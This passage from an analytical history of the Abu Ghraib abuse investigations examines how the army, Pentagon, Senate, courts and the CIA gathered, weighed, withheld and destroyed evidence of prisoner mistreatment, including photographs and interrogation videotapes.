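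Taguba rejected Ryder's finding that nobody had directed the brigade to change its procedures to help interrogators. He agreed that no such order had gone to the brigade or its commanders, but he found it "obvious" from the detectives' interviews that the change had happened at lower levels. Specialist Jason Kennel, a guard, told investigators that intelligence staff would have him take away prisoners' mattresses, sheets and clothes, and that if they wanted this "they needed to give me paperwork". An inspector who looked for a written order would have found none, so both generals could have been reading the paperwork correctly.

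The team also had less than four weeks to cover the whole country's prisons, and Abu Ghraib's staff were used to visitors. One interrogator later said that so many important people came through that he mostly saw a prison getting ready for inspection. He cited this as a reason to doubt that abuse had taken place, but it may better explain why inspectors missed it.

### A complaint without medical records

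After the scandal broke, more prisoners came forward, and detectives from the U.S. Army Criminal Investigation Command (CID) had to decide whether to believe them. One case, in the command's *CID Report of Investigation* (2005), depended largely on records the army had failed to make.

The man who complained, whose name the army has blacked out, had arrived at the start of January 2004. His interrogators considered him a friendly informant. They brought him American food, cigarettes and magazines, and moved him to the cell block only because they couldn't keep guarding him themselves. In June he told investigators that a guard there had punched him and broken his hand by stepping on it. He said the guard had also stripped him in front of female soldiers, put him under a cold shower and cuffed him to his cell door so that he had to stand on his toes. When he complained to an interrogator,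 he said, the guard burned his leg with a cigarette.

The CID agent who interviewed him on 5 June saw a scar on his right thigh consistent with a cigarette burn, but did not photograph it because the office had no camera. On 10 June the CID's office at the prison received a request to arrange a medical examination. Nobody examined him, because he had been transferred to Camp Bucca, another American prison, on 9 June. The army held him for six more months, and the file contains no examination from those months. The agent also looked for a list of the guards on duty on the nights in question and couldn't find one.

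Two interrogators confirmed part of his story. They said he had complained the next day about showering in front of a woman, and one recalled a loud confrontation with the guards over it. Before asking for a lawyer, the main suspect told an agent that there had been an incident but said it wasn't violent. Another agent knew this suspect as someone who stepped on prisoners' hands.

There were also reasons to doubt the man's account. One interrogator had seen him six days a week for months and noticed no injury except a broken thumb, which the man blamed on the Iraqi police. The interrogator called him a hypochondriac who exaggerated, sometimes grossly. The prisoner had recently failed a polygraph test and lost his privileges. His dates for the abuse also do not match the interrogators' dates for the shower.

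In July 2004 an army lawyer advised that the abuse had not happened and that the man had probably committed a crime by making a false statement. The CID closed the case in August with several witnesses still to interview. In a note in the file, a supervisor told the agent that they needed to "explain away" the unfinished leads.

CID headquarters, by then under General Ryder's command, had the case reopened in March 2005. It pointed out that the agent had seen a scar that nobody had photographed or examined. But the man had left custody in December, and the army no longer knew where he was. When agents reached the warrant officer who had supposedly confronted the guards, he remembered nothing about it. In August 2005 the CID found the allegations credible. A month later it reversed its finding on the assault, but accepted that an unidentified female guard had mistreated the man by watching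 him shower.

The lawyer who advised on the final decision gave four reasons for concluding that the assault had not occurred as alleged. There was no medical documentation, the man had waited six months to report it, an interrogator thought he was a hypochondriac, and nobody could establish the age or cause of the scar. The first and last of these resulted from the army's own omissions. A photograph and a doctor's opinion in June 2004 might have helped to date the scar, or shown that it wasn't a burn. The delay was less than five months, not six, and the man said he had told an interrogator at the time.

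A summary published with the file in an online archive mentions an assessment that found no evidence to justify calling the allegations unfounded and recommended reopening the case. The summary gives no date, so the assessment may refer to the first closure or the second, but its criticism applies to both. The evidence was probably too weak to convict anyone, but the CID had gone further and concluded that the assault did not happen.

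### When a missing record means something

A missing record is evidence against an event only if the event would probably have produced one. If army doctors had examined every prisoner weekly and recorded every burn, a chart showing no burn would have been strong evidence against this man's claim. But nobody examined him after he complained, so the army would have had no medical evidence of a burn whether or not a guard had burned him.

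Taguba himself drew a conclusion from missing records, with better reason. Several witnesses insisted that soldiers at Abu Ghraib had received regular training in handling prisoners, but they could not produce a sign-in sheet, any other documentation or a soldier who remembered what the training covered. Regular classes for a battalion normally leave some trace, so the lack of any was good evidence that the soldiers had received little or no training. But an investigator can be wrong about which records should exist. Karpinski sent the 320th Battalion's commander away for about two weeks that autumn and put another officer in his place. This certainly happened, although Taguba could find no order for it, an absence he said was without precedent in his career.

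The CID was more careful in a second *CID Report of Investigation* (2005). A man arrested in April 2004 said that a guard at a holding site near Baghdad airport had broken his nose with an elbow and kicked him in the kidneys. A medical check on the day of his capture had found only a graze on his left leg, and the site's duty log and interrogation reports contained no record of abuse. The CID nevertheless concluded that it could neither prove nor disprove the assault. That conclusion was right, because the medical check may have taken place before the alleged beating and agents had not interviewed the guards.

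An official record also helped this man. When he reached Abu Ghraib on 13 April, the medical staff who screened him wrote down his claim that an American soldier had broken his nose. They noted no injury, so the entry does not prove the assault. But it shows that he made the allegation within two weeks and did not first think of it in June.

In the first case, the agent used the interrogation log to work out who had questioned the man on which dates, and the CID then traced several of them to bases in Texas, Honduras and Germany. The log was especially valuable because the prisoner couldn't have named them. One interrogator told the CID that he had used a false name with the prisoner to protect his own identity, and that his colleagues commonly did the same.

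Official channels could also lead to charges without photographs. In May 2003 soldiers from another company reported to the brigade's command that four members of the 320th Battalion had beaten prisoners arriving at Camp Bucca. The CID investigated, and the army charged all four. By June the battalion was guarding prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and Taguba found no evidence that Karpinski or the battalion's commander had done anything to prevent such abuse from happening again.

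## The army and Pentagon inquiries

The CID's detectives tried to establish who had committed which crimes. Between January 2004 and November 2008, the army, the Pentagon and the Senate also ran broader inquiries into why the abuse had happened. These reached different conclusions about how far up responsibility went, in large part because of who ordered each inquiry and whom its leaders had authority to investigate.

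### Taguba and the guards' brigade

On 19 January 2004, six days after Darby went to the detectives, Lieutenant General Sanchez asked for an officer of at least major general's rank to investigate the 800th Military Police Brigade. The request went to US Central Command, which oversaw American forces in the Middle East, and from there to Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded its ground forces. McKiernan appointed Taguba, one of his deputies, on 31 January. According to the *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*, Taguba's orders covered that brigade, including its training and leadership, from 1 November 2003. They left out the 205th Military Intelligence Brigade and Sanchez's headquarters, which had issued interrogation rules in September and October.

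Taguba had about a month to investigate. His team spent a day looking round the prison, viewed the photographs and videos, and read about fifty statements that the CID had taken. He adopted those statements without questioning the witnesses again. He and his deputy then interviewed more than forty people, including Karpinski, who spoke to them for over four hours.

Karpinski testified that she regularly visited the prisons where her soldiers worked. Taguba found that the detailed calendar kept by her aide did not support this, and he recommended a reprimand for misleading him, among other failings. The Army Inspector General's *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski* later upheld the charge of dereliction of duty but found the charge of misrepresentation unsubstantiated. The two inquiries may have disagreed because the calendar was decent evidence of where she went but much weaker evidence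 that she lied about it.

Taguba listed kinds of abuse rather than counting cases. Confessions, statements and pictures supported thirteen kinds, and detainees had described eight more, with some overlap, that he believed. The evidence also pointed to interrogators as well as guards. Sergeant Javal Davis said in a sworn statement that intelligence staff told the guards things like "Loosen this guy up for us" and complimented Graner on the results. Taguba suspected that Colonel Thomas Pappas, who commanded the intelligence brigade, Lieutenant Colonel Jordan and two civilian contractors were directly or indirectly responsible for the abuse. He could only recommend that the army discipline them and open a separate inquiry.

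*Abuse Resulted From Leadership Failure, Taguba Tells Senators* (Gilmore, 2004) quotes Taguba as telling the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that the guards acted "on their own volition" and that his team had found no order, "written or otherwise", telling them to do what they did. Yet Taguba had written, when he rejected Ryder's finding, that somebody "directed" the guards' company to help interrogators. Both statements can be true if nobody ordered the particular acts. Davis also recalled an interrogator saying "Make sure he has a bad night", which left the method to the guard. Three years later Taguba told Seymour Hersh that he thought someone had been guiding the guards, but that he had no legal authority to look higher.

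### How a secret report became public

The army stamped Taguba's report Secret but also marked each paragraph separately, and most were unclassified. It marked the list of what guards had done to prisoners as secret, although detainees' accounts of similar abuse on the next page were unclassified. The list does not seem to contain a military secret, but publishing it was certain to inflame opinion in Iraq. The army also marked as secret a summary of advice from Major General Geoffrey Miller, the commander at the Guantanamo Bay prison, who had visited Iraq in August and September 2003 and wanted guards to help set the conditions for interrogation.

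McKiernan sent the findings up through the army in mid-April but did not send Rumsfeld a copy. Hersh had the report by the end of the month and did not name his source. In early May the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Prison Inquiry* reproduced passages from it, and on 4 May NBC News put the text online as *U.S. Army report on Iraqi prisoner abuse* (2004), with some witnesses' names removed. In 2013 the CIA approved the release of its own copy, which is a printout of the NBC web page.

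The photographs had moved up the chain of command just as slowly. The Independent Panel to Review DoD Detention Operations (2004), chaired by James Schlesinger, examined why. Officers who saw the pictures on 14 January did not realise how much they would matter and did not recommend showing them to anyone more senior. Sanchez told the panel that he had kept them inside the criminal investigation because commanders may not interfere with one. So General Myers was unprepared in April when he learned that CBS was going to show them. The panel observed that bad news travels slowly up a large bureaucracy and proposed a separate channel for reporting serious incidents, like one the air force had run since 1998.

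That diagnosis is only partly convincing. By the panel's own chronology, Sanchez's headquarters, Central Command, Myers and Rumsfeld all heard about the issue in January, and a press release announced an investigation on the 16th. But the news reached them only as a bare mention of reported abuse. A separate channel would have helped only if someone had used it to send the pictures.

### The inspector general's survey

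In February 2004 the acting secretary of the army, Les Brownlee, ordered a survey of the army's detention work in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lieutenant General Paul Mikolashek, then the army's inspector general, led it, and the Department of Defense dates his report to 23 July. He examined doctrine and training and did not try to solve crimes or assess individual commanders. His team counted 94 cases of confirmed or possible abuse. He found no failure of the system as a whole and attributed the cases to individuals who ignored known standards and a few leaders who failed to enforce them.

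An inspector who asks whether the army's rules are sound will tend to blame abuses on the people who broke them. A month later, the Schlesinger panel rejected the inspector's conclusion in wording close to his own, writing that the abuses were "more than the failure of a few leaders to enforce proper discipline".

### Fay, Jones and the problem of rank

The separate inquiry Taguba wanted began on 31 March 2004, after Sanchez read Taguba's report. It was a "Procedure 15" investigation, which the army uses for suspected misconduct by its intelligence units. Major General Fay had to find out whether members of the intelligence brigade had asked guards to abuse prisoners, or had encouraged or condoned the abuse.

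Army rules generally require an investigating officer to be senior to anyone whose conduct is in question, so Fay, a two-star general, could not properly investigate Sanchez, who had three stars. Sanchez had also requested the inquiry, which now had to consider whether his own headquarters was at fault. He withdrew from overseeing it in mid-June, according to the army's *Public Affairs Guidance for the Public Release of the Investigation*, and Brownlee put General Paul Kern, who had four stars, in charge. Kern then added Lieutenant General Anthony Jones, who had the same rank as Sanchez, and told him to investigate the levels of command above the intelligence brigade without repeating Fay's work. By then Fay had been investigating for almost three months.

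Jones and Fay, in *Investigation of Intelligence Activities at Abu Ghraib*, report that Fay's team conducted over 170 interviews for its half of the inquiry. For his half, Jones interviewed only two people, Sanchez and his chief intelligence officer, and otherwise relied on documents and on statements that Fay's team had collected.

Fay found that 27 members of the intelligence brigade had allegedly asked guards to abuse prisoners, encouraged or tolerated abuse, taken part in it, or broken the rules for interrogation. The Schlesinger panel put the number of alleged incidents in the Jones and Fay inquiry at 44. Fay worked from the same CID photographs as Taguba and found only one more picture of abuse by intelligence personnel in them. His findings differed from Taguba's mostly because he questioned different people.

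Jones and Fay divided the abuse into two types. They blamed violent and sexual abuse on criminal individuals and said that no policy had caused it "directly or indirectly". They attributed some use of dogs and some removal of clothing to confusion about the rules, because guidance had arrived in Iraq from several places and some soldiers may honestly have thought that superiors condoned such methods. Under this division, a general's memo could have led only to the milder type.

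Jones found that Sanchez's memos had led indirectly to some of that milder abuse, that Sanchez and his deputy had failed to ensure proper oversight of detention, and that their staff had reacted inadequately to early warnings. Jones, a lieutenant general like Sanchez, nevertheless concluded that Sanchez and his staff had "performed above expectations", given how few people they had and how quickly the insurgency had grown. Kern had not asked Jones to assess the war effort, though the conclusion may be fair as a verdict on it.

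### Inquiries for the secretary of defense

Rumsfeld chartered the Schlesinger panel on 12 May 2004, two weeks after the CBS broadcast, to advise him on what had caused the abuse and how to prevent more of it. Schlesinger and another member, Harold Brown, had both been secretary of defense. The other members were Tillie Fowler, a former congresswoman, and Charles Horner, a retired air force general. The panel could question officials of any rank, and it interviewed Rumsfeld twice, as well as his deputy and the head of Central Command. But its members worked for the man whose decisions they were reviewing, and they did not investigate individual cases themselves.

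The panel counted about 300 allegations of abuse in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantanamo. Investigators had completed 155 cases and substantiated 66, of which 55 were in Iraq. In nearly a tenth of the alleged cases the chain of command had ignored reports of abuse, and more than once a commander was complicit. The ignored reports are probably the panel's most useful finding about records, since they mean that somebody had reported the abuse and superiors had not acted.

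The panel found no evidence that senior officials had issued "a policy of abuse", but it also found "institutional and personal responsibility at higher levels". It traced harsh interrogation methods from a list that Rumsfeld approved for Guantanamo in December 2002 to Afghanistan and then to Iraq, where nobody limited them properly. It wrote that the methods "migrated", a word that avoids the question of who carried them. The panel was mild in its main criticism of Rumsfeld himself, saying that he might have settled on the right policy four months sooner if he had listened to a wider range of lawyers at the start.

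The Independent Panel to Review DoD Detention Operations had little access to the CIA. It interviewed one of the agency's lawyers, but an internal panel memo calls the CIA's role "a gap in our coverage", and the final report states that the panel lacked full access. Jones and Fay had faced the same limit when they looked into the ghost detainees, and they referred that question to the Pentagon's inspector general.

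Vice Admiral Albert Church, the navy's inspector general, ran a longer review, also for Rumsfeld, of interrogation across the Defense Department. The Pentagon presented his findings in March 2005. He counted 71 substantiated cases of abuse and found no link between them and the approved interrogation methods. According to PBS, he did fault the chain of command for not reacting to early warning signs.

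These counts are not comparable. Mikolashek included possible cases, the Jones and Fay figure covers allegations at a single prison, and Church had a later cut-off date than the panel. The panel also noted that only about a third of its 66 cases involved interrogation, which seems to support the view that policy was not the main problem. The true share may well have been higher, because a case counts as substantiated only when investigators can find evidence. Interrogators worked behind closed doors without cameras, and cases involving the CIA were the hardest to examine.

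The inquiries were also not independent of one another. Taguba adopted the CID's statements, Jones read Fay's and Taguba's work, and the panel read everyone's. In its memo, the panel asked for early access to data from unfinished inquiries and said it presumed there would be "no major surprises". Several of these reports agree that nobody senior ordered the abuse, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they drew on much of the same testimony and none of the inquiries had full access to the CIA.

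### The Senate follows the documents

The Senate Armed Services Committee stood outside the chain of command, so rank did not protect generals from its questions. It was also much slower than the military inquiries. The Levin Center's *Congress Investigates the Torture and Mistreatment of War Detainees* (2024) describes a five-year effort, from 2004 to 2009. For the committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008), staff read more than 200,000 pages, interviewed over 70 people and sent written questions to more than 200, and the committee issued two subpoenas. The committee investigated where the abusive methods had come from and did not try to count cases.

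The committee, however, depended on the Defense Department, which supplied most of the documents and had to clear the finished text. The committee approved the report on 20 November 2008, but the full version came out only on 21 April 2009. That day its chairman, Levin (2009), told the Senate in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* that the department had been reviewing the report for declassification in the meantime.

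In the SERE training programme (survival, evasion, resistance and escape), instructors strip American soldiers, hood them and put them in stress positions so that they know what to expect from an enemy who ignores the Geneva Conventions. Some of the methods go back to Chinese interrogators in the Korean War, who used them to get false confessions. In October 2002 officers at Guantanamo asked permission to use similar methods on prisoners. Some of their staff had attended training based on SERE. Rumsfeld approved most of the list on 2 December. He wrote beside a four-hour limit on standing that he stood for eight to ten hours a day.

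He withdrew the approval six weeks later, after the navy's top lawyer threatened to record his objections in a signed memo. By then a copy of it had gone from Guantanamo to Afghanistan, and an intelligence officer there, Captain Carolyn Wood, had seen a slide presentation that listed the methods. Special operations troops in Afghanistan wrote some of them into their own procedures, which a sister unit took to Iraq. Wood, who was running interrogations at Abu Ghraib in the summer of 2003, obtained the sister unit's policy and sent it to her superiors, almost unchanged, as a proposal for the prison. On 14 September Sanchez signed a policy that allowed stress positions and dogs. Central Command's lawyers objected, and he replaced it on 12 October with a version that left it unclear whether interrogators could still use dogs.

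The Schlesinger panel had already reported much of this in 2004. The committee added names, dates and evidence that officials had been warned. In November 2002 the army, navy, air force and marines had all raised legal concerns about the Guantanamo request in writing. Captain Jane Dalton, Myers's legal adviser, began a thorough review. She testified that Myers then told her to stop because the Pentagon's general counsel, William Haynes, was worried, among other things, that people would see the request and the services' analysis of it. Neither man recalled this, but neither disputed her account. Haynes first testified that he had not known the services' memos existed, and later said he was not sure. The memos were still in the files, so the committee could show that the services had objected without relying on anyone's memory.

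The logbook entry about a prisoner stripped at military intelligence's request dates from 16 September, two days after Sanchez signed his policy, but Fay found that the policy did not include removing clothes. He traced the practice through Guantanamo and Afghanistan, and thought it had been "imported" to Abu Ghraib.

### Who was punished

Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers. Graner received the longest sentence, ten years, and none of the eleven ranked above staff sergeant.

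Officers received much lighter punishments. The army relieved Karpinski of her command, and in 2005 President Bush approved her demotion to colonel. Pappas lost his command and received a reprimand and a fine of $8,000. Jordan was the only officer the army court-martialled over Abu Ghraib. The court convicted him only of disobeying an order not to discuss Fay's investigation, and a general later threw out that conviction.

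In the spring of 2005 the army's inspector general, by then Stanley Green, reviewed the officers whom the earlier reports had criticised. According to PBS, he cleared Sanchez and Sanchez's deputy, chief intelligence officer and top lawyer. Three and a half years later the Senate committee called the interrogation policies that Sanchez had approved "a direct cause of detainee abuse in Iraq". The army's review remained classified, apart from a press release and what officials leaked, so outsiders could not compare its reasoning with the committee's.

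### A few soldiers or a policy

In May 2004 Bush blamed the abuse on "a few American troops" who had dishonoured the country. This essentially remained the administration's position, and Taguba's evidence, which contained no order for the abuse, seemed to support it. Levin accused senior officials of trying to shift the blame onto low-ranking soldiers. The ACLU (2008) welcomed the committee's conclusions as confirmation of what it had long believed and called for an outside special prosecutor.

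The two sides were partly talking about different acts. No inquiry found that anyone senior had ordered a human pyramid or a sexual assault. The Schlesinger panel noted that the day shift in the same cell block, working in the same conditions, behaved far better than the night shift, which is good evidence that the abuse depended partly on Graner and his friends. But officials had approved stripping, stress positions and dogs in writing for use elsewhere. The committee could trace that paperwork most of the way to the prison, so the administration's account of those practices is wrong.

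Whether the approved methods encouraged the unapproved ones is harder to settle. Jones and Fay denied even an indirect link in their joint summary. But in a passage that the committee quotes, Fay wrote that forced nudity had contributed to an environment that appeared "to condone depravity and degradation". This passage is more convincing than the summary, because a guard who has spent weeks stripping prisoners at an interrogator's request has learned that ordinary rules do not apply to them, even if nobody tells him what to do next. The committee also concluded that the approvals had conveyed a message that degrading treatment was appropriate, and that standards had eroded as a result. Its argument rests on timing and common sense, though, and it could not show that any particular guard had heard of Rumsfeld's list.

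### What the photographs had not shown

The internal inquiries found much that the photographs did not show. Fay's interviews led him to 27 intelligence personnel and to abuse that nobody had photographed, and the panel learned that commanders had ignored earlier reports. The investigators were weaker at judging what they found, especially when it concerned someone of their own rank or above.

The army and Pentagon inquiries also would not have started without the photographs. In August 2006 the Pentagon's inspector general completed a review of how the department had investigated detainee abuse, and FAS's *DoD Inspector General Reviews Detainee Abuse Investigations* quotes its findings. Reports of abuse by special operations troops dated back to June 2003, four months before the worst nights in cell block 1A. The inspector general believed that generals and admirals took up the issue only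 after the abuse at Abu Ghraib became public.

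## Evidence withheld, destroyed and used in court

By May 2004 the guards' photographs were beyond the army's control, but the government still held much more evidence of how it had treated prisoners. The army's detectives had photographs from dozens of other abuse cases, and the CIA had videotaped some of its interrogations. Lawyers, senators and former prisoners spent the next two decades trying to obtain this evidence.

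### The photographs the Pentagon kept

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Am. Civil Liberties Union v. U.S. Dep't of Defense* (2018), traces the longest of these efforts to 7 October 2003, more than six months before the CBS broadcast. That day, the ACLU and four other groups asked the Defense Department and other agencies for records about the treatment of prisoners held abroad. They filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to hand over records unless an exemption applies. Nobody replied, and the groups sued in mid-2004. The case went to Judge Alvin Hellerstein in New York, who was still ruling on it in 2017.

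By the ACLU's count, the government has released more than 100,000 pages since the request that led to the suit. In October 2004 the Defense Department released most of the annexes to Taguba's report, but the ACLU's index shows that it withheld seven and sent them to other agencies for review. Two of these were the detectives' report on the abuse and their interviews from January 2004, which presumably included the statements Taguba had adopted, so the public could read his conclusions before it could read much of the evidence for them.

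The groups also wanted the pictures that Darby had given the detectives. Court papers wrongly say that Darby took them, which shows how easily people lose track of where a photograph came from. Hellerstein later summarised the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *American Civil Liberties Union et al v. Department of Defense et al* (2017). The government first argued that release would invade the privacy of the people in the pictures. Hellerstein looked at the pictures in private and ordered the government to black out anything that could identify someone. The government then claimed an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could endanger a person's life. General Myers warned that the pictures would incite riots and violence against American troops, more than 140,000 of whom were then in Iraq. In September 2005 Hellerstein ordered the pictures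 released anyway, writing that the terrorists there "do not need pretexts for their barbarism". The government appealed, but gave up after a third party published the pictures.

Meanwhile the government had found more photographs in its files, and it fought their release too. In 2008 the appeals court agreed with Hellerstein that the exemption required a danger to a particular individual. The court found a risk spread across all the troops and civilians in two countries too speculative.

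By April 2009 the Obama administration had agreed to comply. Gilmore (2009), in *Pentagon to Release Photos From Detainee Custody Investigations*, reported that the administration would hand over 44 specified pictures and "a substantial number" of others by 28 May. Some came from more than 60 military investigations in Iraq and Afghanistan. A Pentagon spokesman said they did not include the pictures from the Abu Ghraib case, which fits what the department told Mother Jones that June. But in 2017 Hellerstein described the disputed collection as coming from Abu Ghraib and other prisons. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the photographs.

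Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, said in April that much of this material would inevitably become public. But on 13 May President Obama reversed the decision to release it. Iraq's prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, had pleaded with him to keep the photographs secret, warning that they would feed an insurrection and make the country ungovernable. The administration asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in October, before the court acted, Congress changed the law.

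The Protected National Security Documents Act covers photographs taken between 11 September 2001 and 22 January 2009 that relate to the treatment of people whom American forces fought, captured or held abroad. The Pentagon may withhold such a photograph if the secretary of defense certifies that releasing it would endanger American citizens, American troops or government employees overseas. A certification lasts three years, and the secretary can renew it any number of times. Gates signed the first one in November 2009, and the Supreme Court then set aside the 2008 ruling.

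### The argument over safety

The government argued that enemies could exploit the photographs. Rear Admiral Sinclair Harris told Hellerstein that militants could use them for propaganda and recruitment, and that photographs were much more dangerous in this way than written descriptions. He said Islamic State was particularly interested in images of American detention. In 2015 the general in charge of US Africa Command argued that even pictures with the identifying details removed would put lives at risk. The acting commander in Afghanistan feared insider attacks on coalition forces.

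Hellerstein replied that similar pictures had been public for years without apparent repercussions, and that far fewer Americans were now serving in Iraq, as advisers. He was most troubled by how little the Pentagon would tell him about its decisions. He had accepted the first certification in 2011, largely because of Maliki's plea. For the second, in 2012, one Pentagon lawyer sorted the photographs into three groups and sent commanders a sample of five to ten from each. The commanders recommended withholding all of the photographs. In 2014 Hellerstein ruled that this was not enough, because the secretary had to consider each photograph individually.

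The Pentagon reviewed the photographs more thoroughly the next time. Lawyers and officers went through every one in three rounds, and in February 2016 the department released 198, which according to Courthouse News documented prisoners' wounds. The department withheld the rest and did not disclose how many there were, how the reviewers had sorted them or what made a picture dangerous. Hellerstein had offered to receive these details in private. In January 2017 he ordered the release of the remaining photographs, reasoning that he could not review a decision without knowing the criteria for it.

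In August 2018 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed him. It held that the secretary's decision only had to be "logical and plausible", and that judges are badly placed to second-guess generals about threats to their troops. The court also thought the release of 198 pictures tended to confirm that the reviewers had judged each photograph separately. That seems right, but the release may also mean that the earlier certifications, which covered every photograph, had included some that were safe to publish.

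Neither side could prove its prediction. Hellerstein's observation that nothing much had happened is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many attackers the earlier pictures had motivated. The generals' fears were plausible because the same enemies still had the same reasons to attack. The problem with the safety argument is that it gets stronger as the abuse gets worse, because crueller photographs make better propaganda. The Act leaves the judgement about safety to the head of the department whose soldiers took the pictures, and after the 2018 ruling a court will check little more than whether his staff followed a sensible procedure.

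### Ninety-two videotapes

The ACLU's request also covered the CIA, which in 2002 had filmed two prisoners at a secret prison in Thailand. It had 90 tapes of Abu Zubaydah, whom it believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda, and two of Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whom it suspected of planning the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*. Unlike the guards' pictures, the tapes were an official record. The officers had started filming partly to protect the agency. Abu Zubaydah had been seriously wounded when he was captured, and they wanted a record of his medical care in case he died.

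In May 2003 the staff of John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, compared the tapes with the prison's logs and with its cables, the written messages that officers sent to headquarters. Helgerson reported the results in *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), which remained secret for years. His staff found that interrogators had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah 83 times, pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he could not breathe. Eleven tapes were blank, two more were almost blank and two were broken. The written records also showed two waterboarding sessions within a 21-hour period for which there was no footage.

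The comparison revealed this gap but could not explain it. Someone may have erased the footage, or the camera may have been off.

Two reviews of the same tapes also reached different conclusions. A CIA lawyer watched them late in 2002 and reported that they matched both the written record and the Justice Department's guidance. Helgerson's staff noticed that the interrogators had continuously poured large volumes of water, whereas the department had approved a small, controlled amount. A third reviewer could have settled the disagreement as long as the tapes existed.

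CIA officers destroyed all 92 tapes on 9 November 2005, a week after *The Washington Post* revealed the agency's network of secret prisons. Jose Rodriguez, the head of the agency's clandestine service, gave the order, and the CIA's top lawyer, John Rizzo, learned of it afterwards. Rodriguez said he wanted to protect officers whose faces appeared on the tapes. An internal email, which the agency released in the ACLU's suit in 2010, suggests another motive. Its author wrote that Rodriguez thought the tapes would be devastating for the CIA if the public saw them, and that any criticism for destroying them would be mild by comparison.

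The public learned of the destruction in December 2007. The ACLU then asked Hellerstein to hold the CIA in contempt, because he had given the government until 15 October 2004 to produce or identify the records the ACLU wanted. He declined in 2011 but ordered the agency to pay legal costs. A federal prosecutor, John Durham, investigated for almost three years and charged nobody over the tapes.

### What the cables preserved

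Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, told senators that the cables were a more than adequate substitute for the tapes. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent staff to read the cables, and they found that the interrogations had been much harsher than the agency had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study. The CIA gave the committee's staff access to more than six million pages of cables, emails, memos and other records.

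In December 2014 the committee published a summary, *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program*. The staff counted 119 prisoners, although the CIA had told Congress it had held fewer than a hundred. At least 26 did not meet the government's own standard for detention. The staff also found from the agency's records that waterboarding made Abu Zubaydah vomit and convulse, and that in at least one session he became unresponsive, with bubbles rising through his open mouth.

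This paperwork probably outlived the tapes for mostly practical reasons. The tapes were a single set in one overseas office, so one order could get rid of them. A cable went from the prison to headquarters, where people forwarded it, replied to it and quoted it in memos. To erase one session from the written record, somebody would have had to find every message that mentioned it. Copying had also protected the guards' photographs.

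The CIA also needed its cables. Interrogators used them to ask permission for particular methods and had good reason to keep proof that headquarters had agreed, and analysts wanted the prisoners' answers that the cables contained. By contrast, the officers who made the tapes told the agency's lawyers that they had rarely, if ever, used the tapes to write reports.

Cables also look much less damaging than film. Anyone can understand a minute of a waterboarding tape, but the cables described the same events in official language across thousands of messages, which Senate staff took years to piece together. The cables made the tapes easier to destroy, because the agency could argue that it still had an accurate account.

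The cables were a poorer record than the tapes because the interrogators who wrote them were describing their own conduct. Helgerson's staff had discovered the excess water by watching the tapes, and no later investigator can repeat that check. Some prisons also kept far fewer written records than others. At a site in Afghanistan that the study calls COBALT, the CIA kept few formal records of its prisoners. One of them, Gul Rahman, died there in November 2002, probably of hypothermia, after officers had left him chained and half naked on a bare concrete floor.

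The CIA sent the committee its objections in June 2013. It admitted that it had managed the programme badly in the early days and had not held enough people to account. But it rejected two of the study's main conclusions: that the harsh methods had produced no unique intelligence, and that the agency had systematically misled Congress and the White House. It also complained that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved. The committee replied that some of the same people were under investigation by Durham, whose inquiry had expanded in 2009 to include the treatment of prisoners. It added that the staff had used transcripts of the inspector general's earlier interviews.

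The CIA's complaint is fair about motives. A cable can show that an official gave Congress a false figure, but it may not show whether he knew it was false. The complaint is much weaker on the number of prisoners or the dates of interrogations, for which a document from the time is usually better evidence than an officer's memory ten years later.

### The search of the committee's computers

The Senate staff had to read the documents on computers the CIA had set up in a building it leased in Virginia. The agency was supposed to stay out of the staff's part of the network. In a March 2014 Senate speech, the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said that in 2010 CIA personnel had removed about 920 documents or pages that her staff could already read.

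She also described the Panetta review, a set of internal CIA summaries of the same records. By her account, its conclusions matched some of the study's findings that the agency was now disputing. Her staff had found the review on the network and taken part of it back to the Senate. In January 2014 the CIA's new director, John Brennan, told her that his personnel had searched the staff's files to find out how they got the review.

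The CIA suspected that the staff had obtained the review improperly, and its acting general counsel reported them to the Justice Department for a possible crime. Feinstein said they had found it with the search tool the agency had supplied. In July the CIA's inspector general concluded that five agency employees had improperly gained or arranged access to the staff's files, and that the referral to the Justice Department was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department declined to pursue either side, and a review board appointed by Brennan recommended no discipline, partly because the rules for the network had been unclear.

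The Senate committee had the authority to oversee the CIA, but it depended on the agency's computers to do so, and documents it had already read could disappear from them.

### A jury hears the evidence

Former prisoners lacked the committee's authority and access. In 2008 four of them sued CACI Premier Technology, a Virginia company that had supplied the army with civilian interrogators at Abu Ghraib. Three were still in the case when it reached trial: Suhail Al Shimari, a school principal; Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, a fruit seller; and Salah Al-Ejaili, a journalist. The Center for Constitutional Rights, whose lawyers represent the men, reports in *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) that no other lawsuit by victims of American torture after 2001 has reached trial. The first jury could not agree in April 2024. That November a second jury awarded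 each man $14 million, $42 million in all.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit described the evidence in detail when it first upheld the verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026). The men argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with the guards, who abused prisoners to "soften up" detainees for questioning. They did not claim that CACI's employees had physically abused them. Every member of a conspiracy is responsible for what the others do in carrying it out, so the men did not have to prove which interrogator had dealt with them. This helped them a great deal because the government was keeping the interrogators' names secret.

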